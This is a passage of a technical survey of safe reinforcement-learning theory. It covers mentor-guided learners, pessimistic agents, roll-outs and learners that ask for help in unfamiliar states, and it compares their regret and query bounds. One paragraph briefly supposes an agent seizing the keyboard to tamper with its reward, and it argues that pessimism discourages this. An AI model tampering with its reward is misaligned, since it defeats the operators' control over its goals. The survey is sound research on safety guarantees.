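In the comments, a reader objected that such a mentor takes a fatal action with positive probability, so a learner that relies on the mentor also enters a trap with positive probability and must have linear regret. Kosoy replied that this is true of a single fixed policy, but the theorem is about a family of policies, one for each planning horizon. Both the mentor and the learner become more careful as the horizon T grows. A constant 0.01 probability of entering a trap gives an expected loss of about 0.01T, which is linear in T, whereas a probability of 1/√T gives an expected loss of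 about √T.

Another reader's comment explains that the learner's total losses over T steps go to 0 only if the mentor's degree of rationality, r, grows faster than T^(2/3). The learner queries the mentor only if every action has an expected loss of at least 1/(r · T^(1/3)), measured as a share of total value, so its losses from acting alone add up to at most about T^(2/3)/r. It also queries the mentor about T^(2/3) times and loses about 1/r each time, which adds about T^(2/3)/r more.

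Kosoy illustrates this with an example in which one action leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. The probability that the mentor chooses the trap must fall faster than exponentially in T^(2/3), but the mentor may choose the other two actions almost equally often. The mentor then gets about half the possible reward, while the learner's share approaches 1.

The reply answers the objection, but it also limits what the theorem offers in practice. If the mentor's error rate is fixed, the objection still holds, and a human surgeon does not become exponentially more careful because the learner plans further ahead. The 2019 theorem assumes that the mentor never makes a fatal mistake, but the learner still takes calculated risks, and the threshold η depends on the discount factor γ. A designer must therefore choose γ first and tune the learner to it, and a learner tuned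 to 1,000 steps does not become safer in a longer run.

### States that corrupt the mentor or the reward

A mentor can also stop being reliable during the run. Kosoy's examples for a human mentor include sabotage of the channel to the learner, manipulation, and replacement by someone else. The 2017 post on inverse reinforcement learning covers such corruption if the learner can avoid it for a long time and still obtain most of the value. However, the mentor must act as if the learner would do as badly as possible after any corruption. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by then the learner may know enough to detect the corruption and carry on alone.

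*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's next post on the subject, treats corruption as a property of states. In a corrupt state, both the mentor's actions and the observed rewards may be misleading. The mentor has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, where it must also never take an action that could lead to a corrupt one. The learner avoids corruption the same way it avoids traps, by not taking actions that the mentor might never take. The regret bound also requires that the learner can obtain the best long-run reward without entering a corrupt state.

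This result covers environments with traps, because the proof discards only states that the learner cannot reach from the start. Its assumptions are a serious limitation, however. Kosoy points out that they are unrealistic for humans, and that a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe does not represent the case where people use AI to prevent catastrophes that they cannot prevent themselves.

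### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for every computable environment, not just MDPs. Mentee may never see the same state twice, so it cannot check its actions state by state.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts alone, it maximizes expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. It explores only by asking the mentor, and the probability of asking depends on how much it expects to learn. For n steps of following the mentor, the expected information gain is the average change in Mentee's beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after. Let G(n, k) be the gain that Mentee expected k steps ago from following the mentor for n steps from that point. It asks with probability

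the sum, over all n ≥ 1 and k from 0 to n − 1, of 1/(n²(n + 1)) · min(1, c · G(n, k)/n),

where c is a constant. (During the first few steps, k cannot exceed the number of steps so far.) The weights add up to at most 1, so the result is a valid probability. Some facts emerge only after the mentor has acted several times in a row. Because estimates from earlier steps still count, Mentee has a chance of continuing to ask until such a stretch is complete.

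Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of asking the mentor goes to 0 and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Exploration dies out, as it does for the asymptotically optimal agent Inq, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's predictions about following the mentor also become accurate, so if it were doing worse than the mentor, it would eventually detect this and change its behaviour.

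Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on an average of 6.7% of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor and more than each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

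The theorem guarantees little about safety, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from the situation Mentee has already reached. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts alone, it may generalize badly and destroy itself.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness by changing how the learner acts on its own. The agent selects world-models in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a level β. The agent then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.

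Suppose three models have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar action has a value of 0.5 under all three, and a new action has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The new action's expected value is 0.78, so a learner like Mentee would take it and accept a 10% chance of disaster. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also takes the new action. With β = 0.95, it considers all three, so the new action's worst-case value is 0 and the agent prefers the familiar one.

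A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it needs the mentor to show it better behaviour. On each step, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It hands the decision to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over a decision goes to 0. The proof assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some positive minimum.

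The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let w be the prior probability of a "twin" of the true world, which is identical until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The probability that the agent ever causes the first occurrence of E by its own action is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin almost certainly stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The proof of the "curiosity" theorem uses the opposite imaginary world, in which the untried action leads to maximal reward.

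The designer doesn't have to define E, or even be able to recognize it, as long as the agent's set of world-models contains the twin. But for any fixed β, the theorem is informative only if w is well above 1 − β. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, reducing the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the agent's resulting beliefs as the new prior, which can greatly increase the probability of the true world and its twin.

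The theorem applies to harmless and beneficial events as well as catastrophes, so a very pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to try an untested cure. The theorem offers no protection against an event once it has happened, or if the mentor causes it.

A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages the agent from tampering with its reward. If the reward might be either the number typed at a keyboard or the operators' satisfaction, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value.

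### What the greater generality costs

Neither Mentee nor the pessimistic agent has a regret rate. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. Traps make it impossible to bound regret against the best policy overall in these environments. The results on queries are also weak. A query probability of 1/√t goes to 0 but would still produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps, and the theorems do not guarantee that the probability falls even that fast.

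Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy's learner needs an optimal policy for each hypothesis and must go through the list of hypotheses on every step, which is practical for a short list. Mentee and the pessimistic agent would have to maintain beliefs over an infinite set of models and use those beliefs to plan. The grid experiment was feasible because the beliefs about different cells were separate and an approximate planner looked only six steps ahead. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

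### Roll-outs instead of advice

A learner can also get help without a mentor who knows which actions are safe. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and requests sample runs of it, called roll-outs. A simulator or an expendable copy of the machine could supply them. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the algorithm has "active regret" (the paper's term) of order √T and requests only about log T roll-out transitions. It outperformed R-MAX and UCRL in small grid worlds.

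| Learner | Environments | Performance | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | N known candidate MDPs | Normalized regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) queries |
| Mentee | All computable environments | Eventually at least the mentor's value | Query probability goes to 0 |
| Pessimistic agent | Any countable set of world-models | Eventually at least the mentor's value | Query probability goes to 0 |
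| Active roll-outs | Many MDPs with traps | Active regret of order √T | About log T roll-out transitions |

The factor in front of log T must depend on the MDP. Suppose action a safely earns 0.9 per step, while b earns 1 but may have a small probability p of leading to a trap. Over a million steps, log T is about 14, so with a factor of 10 the learner sees about 140 transitions. If p is 1/140, there is a 37% chance that none of them leads to the trap. The learner then has the same data as if b were safe, and it must take b almost always to keep its regret low if b is safe. It can expect to enter the trap after about 140 steps and lose nearly all the reward. Detecting rarer traps takes proportionally more roll-outs, so the logarithmic rate is reassuring only if the designer can rule out very rare ones.

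### Wrong priors and unsafe mentors

All the Bayesian guarantees assume that the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In the machine example, suppose the lamp is wired backwards, so that b is safe but the lamp is still green 80% of the time. Neither hypothesis allows for this. The learner is safe if the mentor takes b early enough, because that rules out A-safe. But in about 38% of runs, green lights lead it to drop B-safe first, and it then takes a and breaks the machine. With a correct prior, the risk was at most 1/65.

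A larger prior is less likely to leave out the true environment. Mentee's prior covers all computable environments, so the assumption that it includes the true one is mild, but exact calculation is impossible. In Kosoy's algorithm, each added hypothesis weakens the regret bound and may lead to more queries.

Kosoy's learner is also very sensitive to the mentor's mistakes. Suppose A-safe is true and the mentor takes b by accident, but the damage does not show immediately. Under A-safe the mentor never takes b, so the probability of A-safe falls to 0 and can never recover. From then on, the learner takes b on its own. If the damage does show immediately, the observation is impossible under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule would require division by 0. The algorithm can then do anything, and one option Kosoy mentions is to return to the original prior.

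The learner asks the mentor only if some hypothesis about the mentor gives the planned action a probability of exactly 0. If every hypothesis includes a small probability that the mentor takes any given action by mistake, no action has probability 0 and the learner never asks. The version with a soft maximizer avoids this problem by comparing expected losses instead, but it needs a mentor whose mistakes become rarer as the horizon grows.

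A mentor can also be careful but misinformed. Kosoy's post on inverse reinforcement learning considers a mentor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the learner's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, its performance approaches that of the best policy given what the mentor believes. Kosoy argues that this is the most anyone can expect, since the learner cannot avoid a danger that neither the mentor nor the data reveal.

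Mentee and the pessimistic agent may copy a reckless mentor, because their performance theorems guarantee only that they match the mentor's value. Cohen and Hutter still see an advantage in having the mentor choose actions rather than only watch and intervene. A supervisor may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out. Plaut and colleagues also use a mentor who acts, but instead of a prior over environments, they assume that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as good in a similar state.

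## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar states

The Bayesian learners decide when to ask for help by comparing hypotheses. A simpler rule is to ask whenever the current state is unlike the states where the learner has already seen the mentor act.

### Bandits with catastrophes

Early models of learning with outside checks were bandit problems, in which the learner's actions do not affect later situations. Each action has a reward R between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe risk C, and its net payoff is R − C/τ. The risk tolerance τ is the risk that cancels one unit of reward, and it may be as small as 10^−20. Net payoffs can therefore be as low as −1/τ. The regret bounds of standard bandit algorithms are proportional to the range of payoffs, so they are too large to be useful here.

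In the first model, the learner has a training phase in which catastrophes do no harm, because it runs in a simulation or because people evaluate the proposed actions without carrying them out. But dangerous situations are rare. If one in a million is dangerous, the learner needs about three million random situations for a 95% chance of meeting one. It therefore samples situations according to a guess about where catastrophes happen and corrects for the oversampling. If the guess gives every dangerous situation at least 1/a of its true share of the catastrophes, the amount of training needed depends on a but not on τ.

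The second model has no separate training phase. On each step, the learner chooses an action and then decides at random whether to submit it for review or carry it out. A review reveals the action's reward and risk, but the learner earns no reward on that step. Each action has an ideal probability of review, which is proportional to its risk and reaches 1 when the risk is high. The learner receives estimates of these probabilities that are never too low. If the sum of the estimates is at most a constant factor larger than the sum of the ideal probabilities, regret and the number of reviews are both of order T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 reviews in a million steps.

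Both models assume that some action carries no risk, and the estimates of where the danger lies would be very hard to obtain.

### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues do without risk estimates. Their learner observes neither rewards nor risks and learns only from what the mentor does when asked. To make one answer useful in more than one state, they assume local generalization:

|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

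Here μ_t(s, a) is the chance that action a in state s avoids catastrophe on step t, and states are points in n-dimensional space. Both terms on the left evaluate an action in state s. The first is for the action the mentor would take in s, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in s′.

For example, suppose a doctor recommends a second scan for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.05 per millimetre. If the learner makes the same recommendation for a similar patient with a 3.1 mm spot, the risk is at most 0.005 higher than if it had asked the doctor. The assumption could fail if the danger rose abruptly at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would then place the two patients far apart. The learner only needs to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in its memory. It doesn't need to know L or the coordinates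 of the states.

If the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from the more familiar assumption that each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe changes gradually from state to state. When s and s′ are similar, the action the mentor takes in s′ is at least as safe there as the action the mentor would take in s. Each action is about as safe in s as in s′, so the mentor's action from s′ cannot be much worse in s than the mentor's own choice there.

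Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, even when the mentor had taken the learner's action in a very similar state, the learner would have to predict the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even for the simple classes of mentor policies described below.

### Why similarity is not enough

Even with local generalization, a learner that makes a sublinear number of queries can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two actions and whose states are random numbers between 0 and 1. They divide the interval into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has no risk, while the risk of the other action is 0 at the edges of the section and rises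 at rate L to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are harmless at every edge, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

A query reveals the safe action in one section and nothing about the others. If there are far more sections than queries, the learner has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Suppose L = 1 and the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. The proof sets the number of sections, f, to about the geometric mean of these two numbers, or 31,600, so at least about 97% of the sections have no query. The learner takes a wrong action on about 484,000 steps, and each wrong action has an average chance of 1/(4f), or about 0.000008, of causing a catastrophe. The learner's chance of survival is therefore about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive. With 10,000 queries in 100 million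 steps, the learner's chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and T. With fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask once in each section. With T sections, a wrong action would be so mild that a learner that erred on every step would still survive a long run with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

The theorem holds even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of states in advance. Therefore, to guarantee safety, the learner must either keep asking at a constant rate or know more about the mentor.

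### Simple classes of mentor policies

In the proof, the mentor's policy can be any pattern of actions over the f sections, and f grows with T. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity, both for problems with two actions.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of policies that each take action b above some threshold temperature and action a below it has VC dimension 1. At any single temperature, some of these policies take a and others take b, but for any two temperatures, no policy takes b at the lower one and a at the higher one. In the proof of the negative theorem, the VC dimension is f.

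The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible deterministic learner by choosing each state after seeing the learner's earlier predictions. It is infinite for the temperature policies, because the opponent can always pick a temperature in the middle of the range still in doubt and declare the prediction wrong. Each mistake halves the range but never eliminates it, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes indefinitely.

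This opponent needs to choose exact temperatures. With smoothed states, it can choose only a probability distribution over states, and no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution. If the baseline is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, a range of length 0.001 has a probability of at most 0.01. The opponent can no longer target smaller and smaller ranges, and a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

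The positive theorems require either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and smoothed states. In an MDP, smoothness constrains the transition probabilities. An action can lead to a particular state with certainty only if the baseline distribution gives that state a probability of at least σ. At most 1/σ states can meet this condition, which rules out most deterministic environments with infinitely many states.

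### From full feedback to random queries

Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm through three reductions, each of which turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one. The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the learner sees the correct action after every prediction. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, a known algorithm makes at most d mistakes. For VC dimension d and smoothed states, the expected number of mistakes is of order d · log T + 1/σ.

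The algorithm for smoothed states uses a weighted vote. It replaces the class with a finite list of at most (41T)^d policies. For every policy in the class, the list contains one that differs from it only in states with a total baseline probability of at most 1/T. All the policies on the list start with the same weight, and the algorithm divides a policy's weight by e whenever that policy disagrees with the mentor. It predicts each action with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by policies that choose that action. The expected number of mistakes is at most 1.58 times the sum of the natural logarithm of the list's length and the expected number of mistakes made by the best policy on the list, which is at most 1/σ.

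With this method, the learner would have to ask the mentor on every step. The first reduction makes it ask with probability k/T on each step and update its predictions only when it asks. The decision to ask does not depend on the state or the prediction, so the steps with queries are a fair sample of the whole run. They form a shorter run of about k steps with full feedback. If the learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in such a run, it makes at most (T/k) · R(k) in total. For T = 10,000 and k = 1,000, one mistake in the sample corresponds to ten in the whole run.

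### Asking when no similar state supports the action

Ten mistakes may be fatal if each can cause a catastrophe. The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake by adding a test of familiarity with a distance threshold ε. On each step:

1. The prediction algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner searches its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor took the same action. If that state is within ε, the learner takes the proposed action.
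3. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the action.
4. Independently of the test, with probability k/T, it asks the mentor in order to update the prediction algorithm. (If the state is familiar, it still takes its own proposed action.)

Suppose a gauge gives readings between 0 and 1, so n = 1. The mentor takes action b in one of ten equal bands and action a everywhere else. The learner knows this but doesn't know that the band is 0.6 to 0.7. A wrong action adds risk equal to the reading's distance from the nearest edge of the band, so L = 1. The class has a Littlestone dimension of 1, because a learner with full feedback can predict a until it is wrong once. For T = 10,000, Plaut and colleagues' settings are k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. A run might include the following steps.

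| Reading | Proposed action | Nearest stored reading with that action | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | a | None | Asks; the mentor takes a |
| 0.304 | a | 0.300 | Takes a |
| 0.650 | a | 0.300 | Asks; the mentor takes b |
| 0.652 | a | 0.300 | Asks; the mentor takes b |
| 0.598 | a | 0.300 | Asks; the mentor takes a |
| 0.603 | a | 0.598 | Takes a, with an added risk of 0.003 |
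| 0.655 | a | 0.598 | Asks, also as a random query; the mentor takes b |
| 0.657 | b | 0.655 | Takes b |

At 0.652, the learner asks the mentor for help even though it has just seen the mentor act at 0.650, because the mentor chose b there and the prediction algorithm now proposes a. The algorithm learns only from random queries, so it keeps proposing a in this band until the random query at 0.655.

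The one harmful mistake is at 0.603. Whenever the learner acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away. By local generalization, the action's risk is at most Lε higher than that of the mentor's action. The total added risk is therefore at most

L · ε · (T/k) · R(k).

In the example, R(k) is 1, so the total is at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1. The actual risk is lower because the learner asks for help on most of its visits to the band, and it makes only about ten on average before a random query reveals the band. If all readings are equally likely, the total added risk is at most about 0.01.

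The number of queries is harder to bound because the learner can ask in two states within ε of each other, such as the readings 0.650 and 0.652. Plaut and colleagues separate the queries in unfamiliar states into two groups. If the proposed action was wrong, the query is one of the (T/k) · R(k) mistakes, of which there are at most 10 on average. If the proposed action was right, the learner stores the state with that action, so any two such states with the same action must be more than ε apart. At most 100 readings between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.01 apart, so there are at most 200 such queries across the two actions. Including about 1,000 random queries, the learner asks on at most about 1,210 steps, or 12% of the run.

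When there are more than two actions, the learner runs a separate algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The overall bound is the sum of the bounds for these algorithms.

### From avoiding catastrophe to high reward

A learner that does nothing may be perfectly safe but earn no reward. Plaut and colleagues ended their first paper with the open problem of whether a learner can have both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of queries in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Their second paper proves that it can, with the same algorithm. They again define regret by comparing separate runs by the mentor and the learner.

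The proof splits this regret into two parts by adding and subtracting the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states:

- **Worse states:** the mentor's reward in the mentor's own run, minus the reward of the mentor's actions in the states the learner visits.
- **Worse actions:** the reward of the mentor's actions in the states the learner visits, minus the learner's reward there.

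In the first example, suppose the learner breaks the machine on the first step and the mentor never would. The regret of T − 1 is then entirely due to worse states, because even the mentor's actions earn 0 once the machine is broken.

Let R now be the bound on total added risk, 0.1 in the example with the gauge. The learner never observes μ, so its behaviour does not depend on μ. The bound therefore holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, even one unrelated to harm. If the rewards satisfy local generalization, they can replace μ, and the part of the regret due to worse actions is at most R. Otherwise, this part is at most the number of wrong actions, which is still small enough for the final result.

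For the part due to worse states, let Δ_t be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the mentor is in the set at step t and the probability that the learner is. The bound on Δ_t takes four steps:

1. Both runs start in the same way, so Δ_1 = 0.
2. If the learner took the mentor's action in every state, Δ would never increase. It increases only if the learner's action makes some set of next states less likely than the mentor's action would have done.
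3. For each step, let X_t be the set of next states for which this loss of probability is largest, and let μ_t(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to X_t. (Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization for these transition probabilities too.) The sum of all the increases is then the total "added risk" for this μ, so it is at most R.
4. So Δ_t is at most R on every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in states lowers the expected reward by at most R per step.

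Over T steps, the part due to worse states is at most TR. Adding R for worse actions gives a total regret of at most

(T + 1) · R.

The regret is sublinear if R goes to 0 as T grows, which is why the total risk has to be subconstant. The factor T is necessary in environments with traps, because raising the chance of breaking the machine on the first step by R reduces the expected reward by R · (T − 1).

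The same argument explains why a bound on catastrophe can guarantee high reward. In the gambling example, suppose the mentor gambles on the first step, and let X_1 contain only the good state. The learner must then reach the good state nearly as often as the mentor does, so working forever would violate the bound. The learner has to gamble as the mentor does, even though gambling carries a 10% chance of ruin.

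### The final bounds

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Regret is then of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n),

where D^n is the expected nth power of the largest distance between any two states in the run. For a finite Littlestone dimension, the terms in 1/σ disappear. When n is 1, both bounds grow like T^(3/4), but the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. The table applies the bounds on risk, regret and queries to the gauge's policy class, with L = 1.

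| | T = 10,000 | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Random queries | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Queries to cover the interval | 200 | 20,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Total added risk | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regret as a share of T | 10% | 1% |
| Queries as a share of T | 12% | 1% |

Over a longer horizon T, the learner makes more wrong proposals, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. This requires the learner to know T in advance and choose ε accordingly. If T is unknown, a standard technique is to restart the algorithm with longer and longer horizons.

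The general formulas hold for any k and ε, and some other settings give better rates. For n = 1, if k is T^(2/3) and ε is T^(−2/3), regret and the number of queries are both of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the run of 10,000 steps, the learner would then make about 460 random queries and up to 930 to cover the interval. The bound on total added risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.046. Plaut and colleagues' first paper used a different prediction method and needed about T^(5/6) queries for n = 1.

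Unlike the guarantees of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues, these bounds cover infinite sets of states, in which the learner may never see the same state twice.

### What the learner needs to know

The guarantee compares the learner only with the mentor. Kosoy's learner can earn more than its mentor because it knows the rewards, but this learner does not use rewards, so it cannot look for ways to improve on the mentor. It also takes on the mentor's risks. If the mentor's actions carry a total risk of 0.05 in the states the learner visits, the learner's total risk in the run of 10,000 steps can be as high as 0.15.

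The mentor must follow a fixed policy that belongs to a class the learner knows. A doctor who would treat the same patient differently on different days has no such policy. If no policy in the class matches the mentor exactly, the usual bounds on mistakes are of order √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is not good enough for sublinear regret in an MDP. The weighted vote also takes a great deal of computation, because the list can contain about 10^28 policies for T = 10,000 and a VC dimension of 5.

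The most serious requirement is a perfect test of familiarity. Suppose the safe action also depends on whether a valve is open, but the state description omits this. A reading of 0.304 with the valve open then looks familiar because the learner has stored 0.300 with the valve closed, so it acts without asking. The learner can't detect the mistake because it never observes risks. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to perfect detection of inputs unlike the training data, which remains a major open problem. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* points out that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classification but less for agents.

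Even a complete description can make L very large. L doesn't affect how the learner behaves, but the risk bound is proportional to L. With L = 100, the bound for the gauge's policy class exceeds 1 until T reaches 100 million, and it falls to 0.1 only when T reaches a trillion.

### Several mentors, learned tests and no mentor at all

Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner observes the full state. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) drops this assumption and allows several mentors. Its agent is a pessimistic version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations in which it cannot rule out low ones. It also hands some decisions to the mentors, but less often over time. Its regret against the best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε), for a small positive ε, and this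 rate does not get worse with the dimension of the state space. The agent also never takes a simple unsafe action that the mentors would never take. However, no computer can plan exactly with AIXI's prior.

Another approach is to learn the familiarity test from data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert in one environment and then acts in another with different dynamics. In one version, for two actions, the learner trains a separate selector for each of the H steps and stops if the selector rejects a state. The training data are states with the expert's actions from the old environment, and states without actions from both environments.

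The regret in the new environment is at most 2CHγ, where C is the largest possible loss and γ limits how often the selector accepts a state in which the learner would choose the wrong action, measured on an equal mixture of old and new states. For C = 1 and H = 100, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 requires a γ of at most 0.00005. With enough data, the learner also rarely stops in the old environment. The method doesn't need a measure of distance between states, but it does need a record of the states the expert visits in the new environment.

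Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. On each step, their learner sees an input and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, so a catastrophe here is a very large loss of reward. The existing policy earns a positive reward at one familiar input, the origin, and its reward changes at a rate of at most L as the input moves away. The inputs are independent of the learner's actions. Regret compares the learner's reward on each step with that of the better choice.

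Liaw and Plaut prove that, from the start, the learner must take into account how far inputs are from the origin. If their average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which a learner that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. Their algorithm sets a trusted region around the origin, abstains outside it, and commits inside it unless it already has evidence that committing is harmful. The region grows with T, so the learner tolerates larger individual losses in longer runs. For independent inputs from any fixed distribution, the algorithm's expected regret is sublinear, although the bound worsens exponentially with the input dimension.

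Caution doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose that L = 1, T = 1,000 and every input is at distance 1,000 from the origin. Committing may earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the learner can't find out which by abstaining. It may lose 999 the first time it commits, but if it never commits, it may miss a total reward of 1,000. As with the two machines, no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both cases.

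## Working out what each guarantee costs

The table compares the main guarantees by what the designer must know beforehand and by what the learner achieves. It omits logarithms and, except in the first row, the size of the problem.

| Guarantee | Known beforehand | Resets | Comparator | Catastrophe allowed | Regret rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (Jaksch and colleagues) | Every state can be reached from every other | No | Best policy overall | No limit; assumes every mistake is repairable | D · S · √(AT) | One planning problem per phase |
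| MA-OPS (Zuo and Stradi) | A safe policy and a bound on its cost | Yes | Best safe policy | Expected cost up to α in every episode | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | Linear programs, then one convex problem per episode |
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | Some safe policy exists | Yes | Best safe policy | Total excess over α of order √K | √K | One large linear program per episode |
| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | Some safe policy exists | Yes | Best policy within the step-wise limit | Total excess over τ of order √K | √K at worst | One backward recursion per episode |
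| Linear costs (Amani and colleagues) | Features, and a safe action in every state | Yes | Best safe policy | Mean cost up to τ on every step | √K/d | Least-squares fits in every episode |
| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | Safe starting states, where actions lead, how fast danger changes | No | None | None, with probability 1 − δ | None | One model update per measurement |
| Returnability (Moldovan and Abbeel) | A belief over MDPs | No | None | A fixed chance of not getting home, at each decision | None | One MDP and one CMDP per move |
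| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | N hypotheses; a mentor who never takes an unsafe action | No | Best policy overall | A small chance of dropping the true hypothesis | (1 − γ)^(1/4), normalized | N policies, then N checks per step |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | A prior that includes the true world; a mentor | No | Mentor, from the current state | A chance of (1 − β)/w for each new kind of event | None | Feasible only for very simple models |
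| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor's policy class; a test of familiarity | No | Mentor | Added risk that goes to 0 as T grows | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Weights for a list of policies that grows exponentially with the VC dimension |

Comparing how long a run must be before the average regret falls to 0.1 is more useful than comparing regret rates. The rates do not rank the guarantees, because their comparators differ and some rates count episodes while others count steps.

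### How much the rough figures leave out

The calculations below ignore constants and logarithms, so they are only rough. Without them, UCRL2's average regret is 0.1 when T is 100 · D² · S² · A, which is 80,000 steps for the repairable machine with two states, two actions and a diameter of 10. With the constant of 34 and the logarithm for δ = 0.05, it takes 2.3 billion steps, about 28,000 times as many. The constant has a large effect because the length of the run depends on its square.

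All these figures come from upper bounds, so a learner may do much better on a particular problem. A designer can use them to work out when the theorem starts to guarantee good performance, but the learner may start performing well long before then.

### The price of each dimension

For the learner that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states, average regret and the share of steps on which it asks both fall like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the state space. Both reach 0.1 when T is 10^(2n+2).

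| Dimension n | Steps T | Time at one step per second | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 3 hours | 10^3 |
| 2 | 10^6 | 12 days | 10^5 |
| 3 | 10^8 | 3 years | 10^7 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 3 × 10^14 years | 10^21 |

Better settings for the query rate and the distance threshold make the required run only ten times shorter. These are the settings that gave a rate of T^(2/3) for n = 1, and they correspond to T^(2n/(2n+1)) in general. Raising L from 1 to 10 squares the required number of steps, so even the one-dimensional problem needs 10^8 steps.

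Plaut and colleagues attribute the exponent to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. They also point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite sets of states in which every mistake is recoverable. This suggests that high-dimensional states weaken the bound more than traps do.

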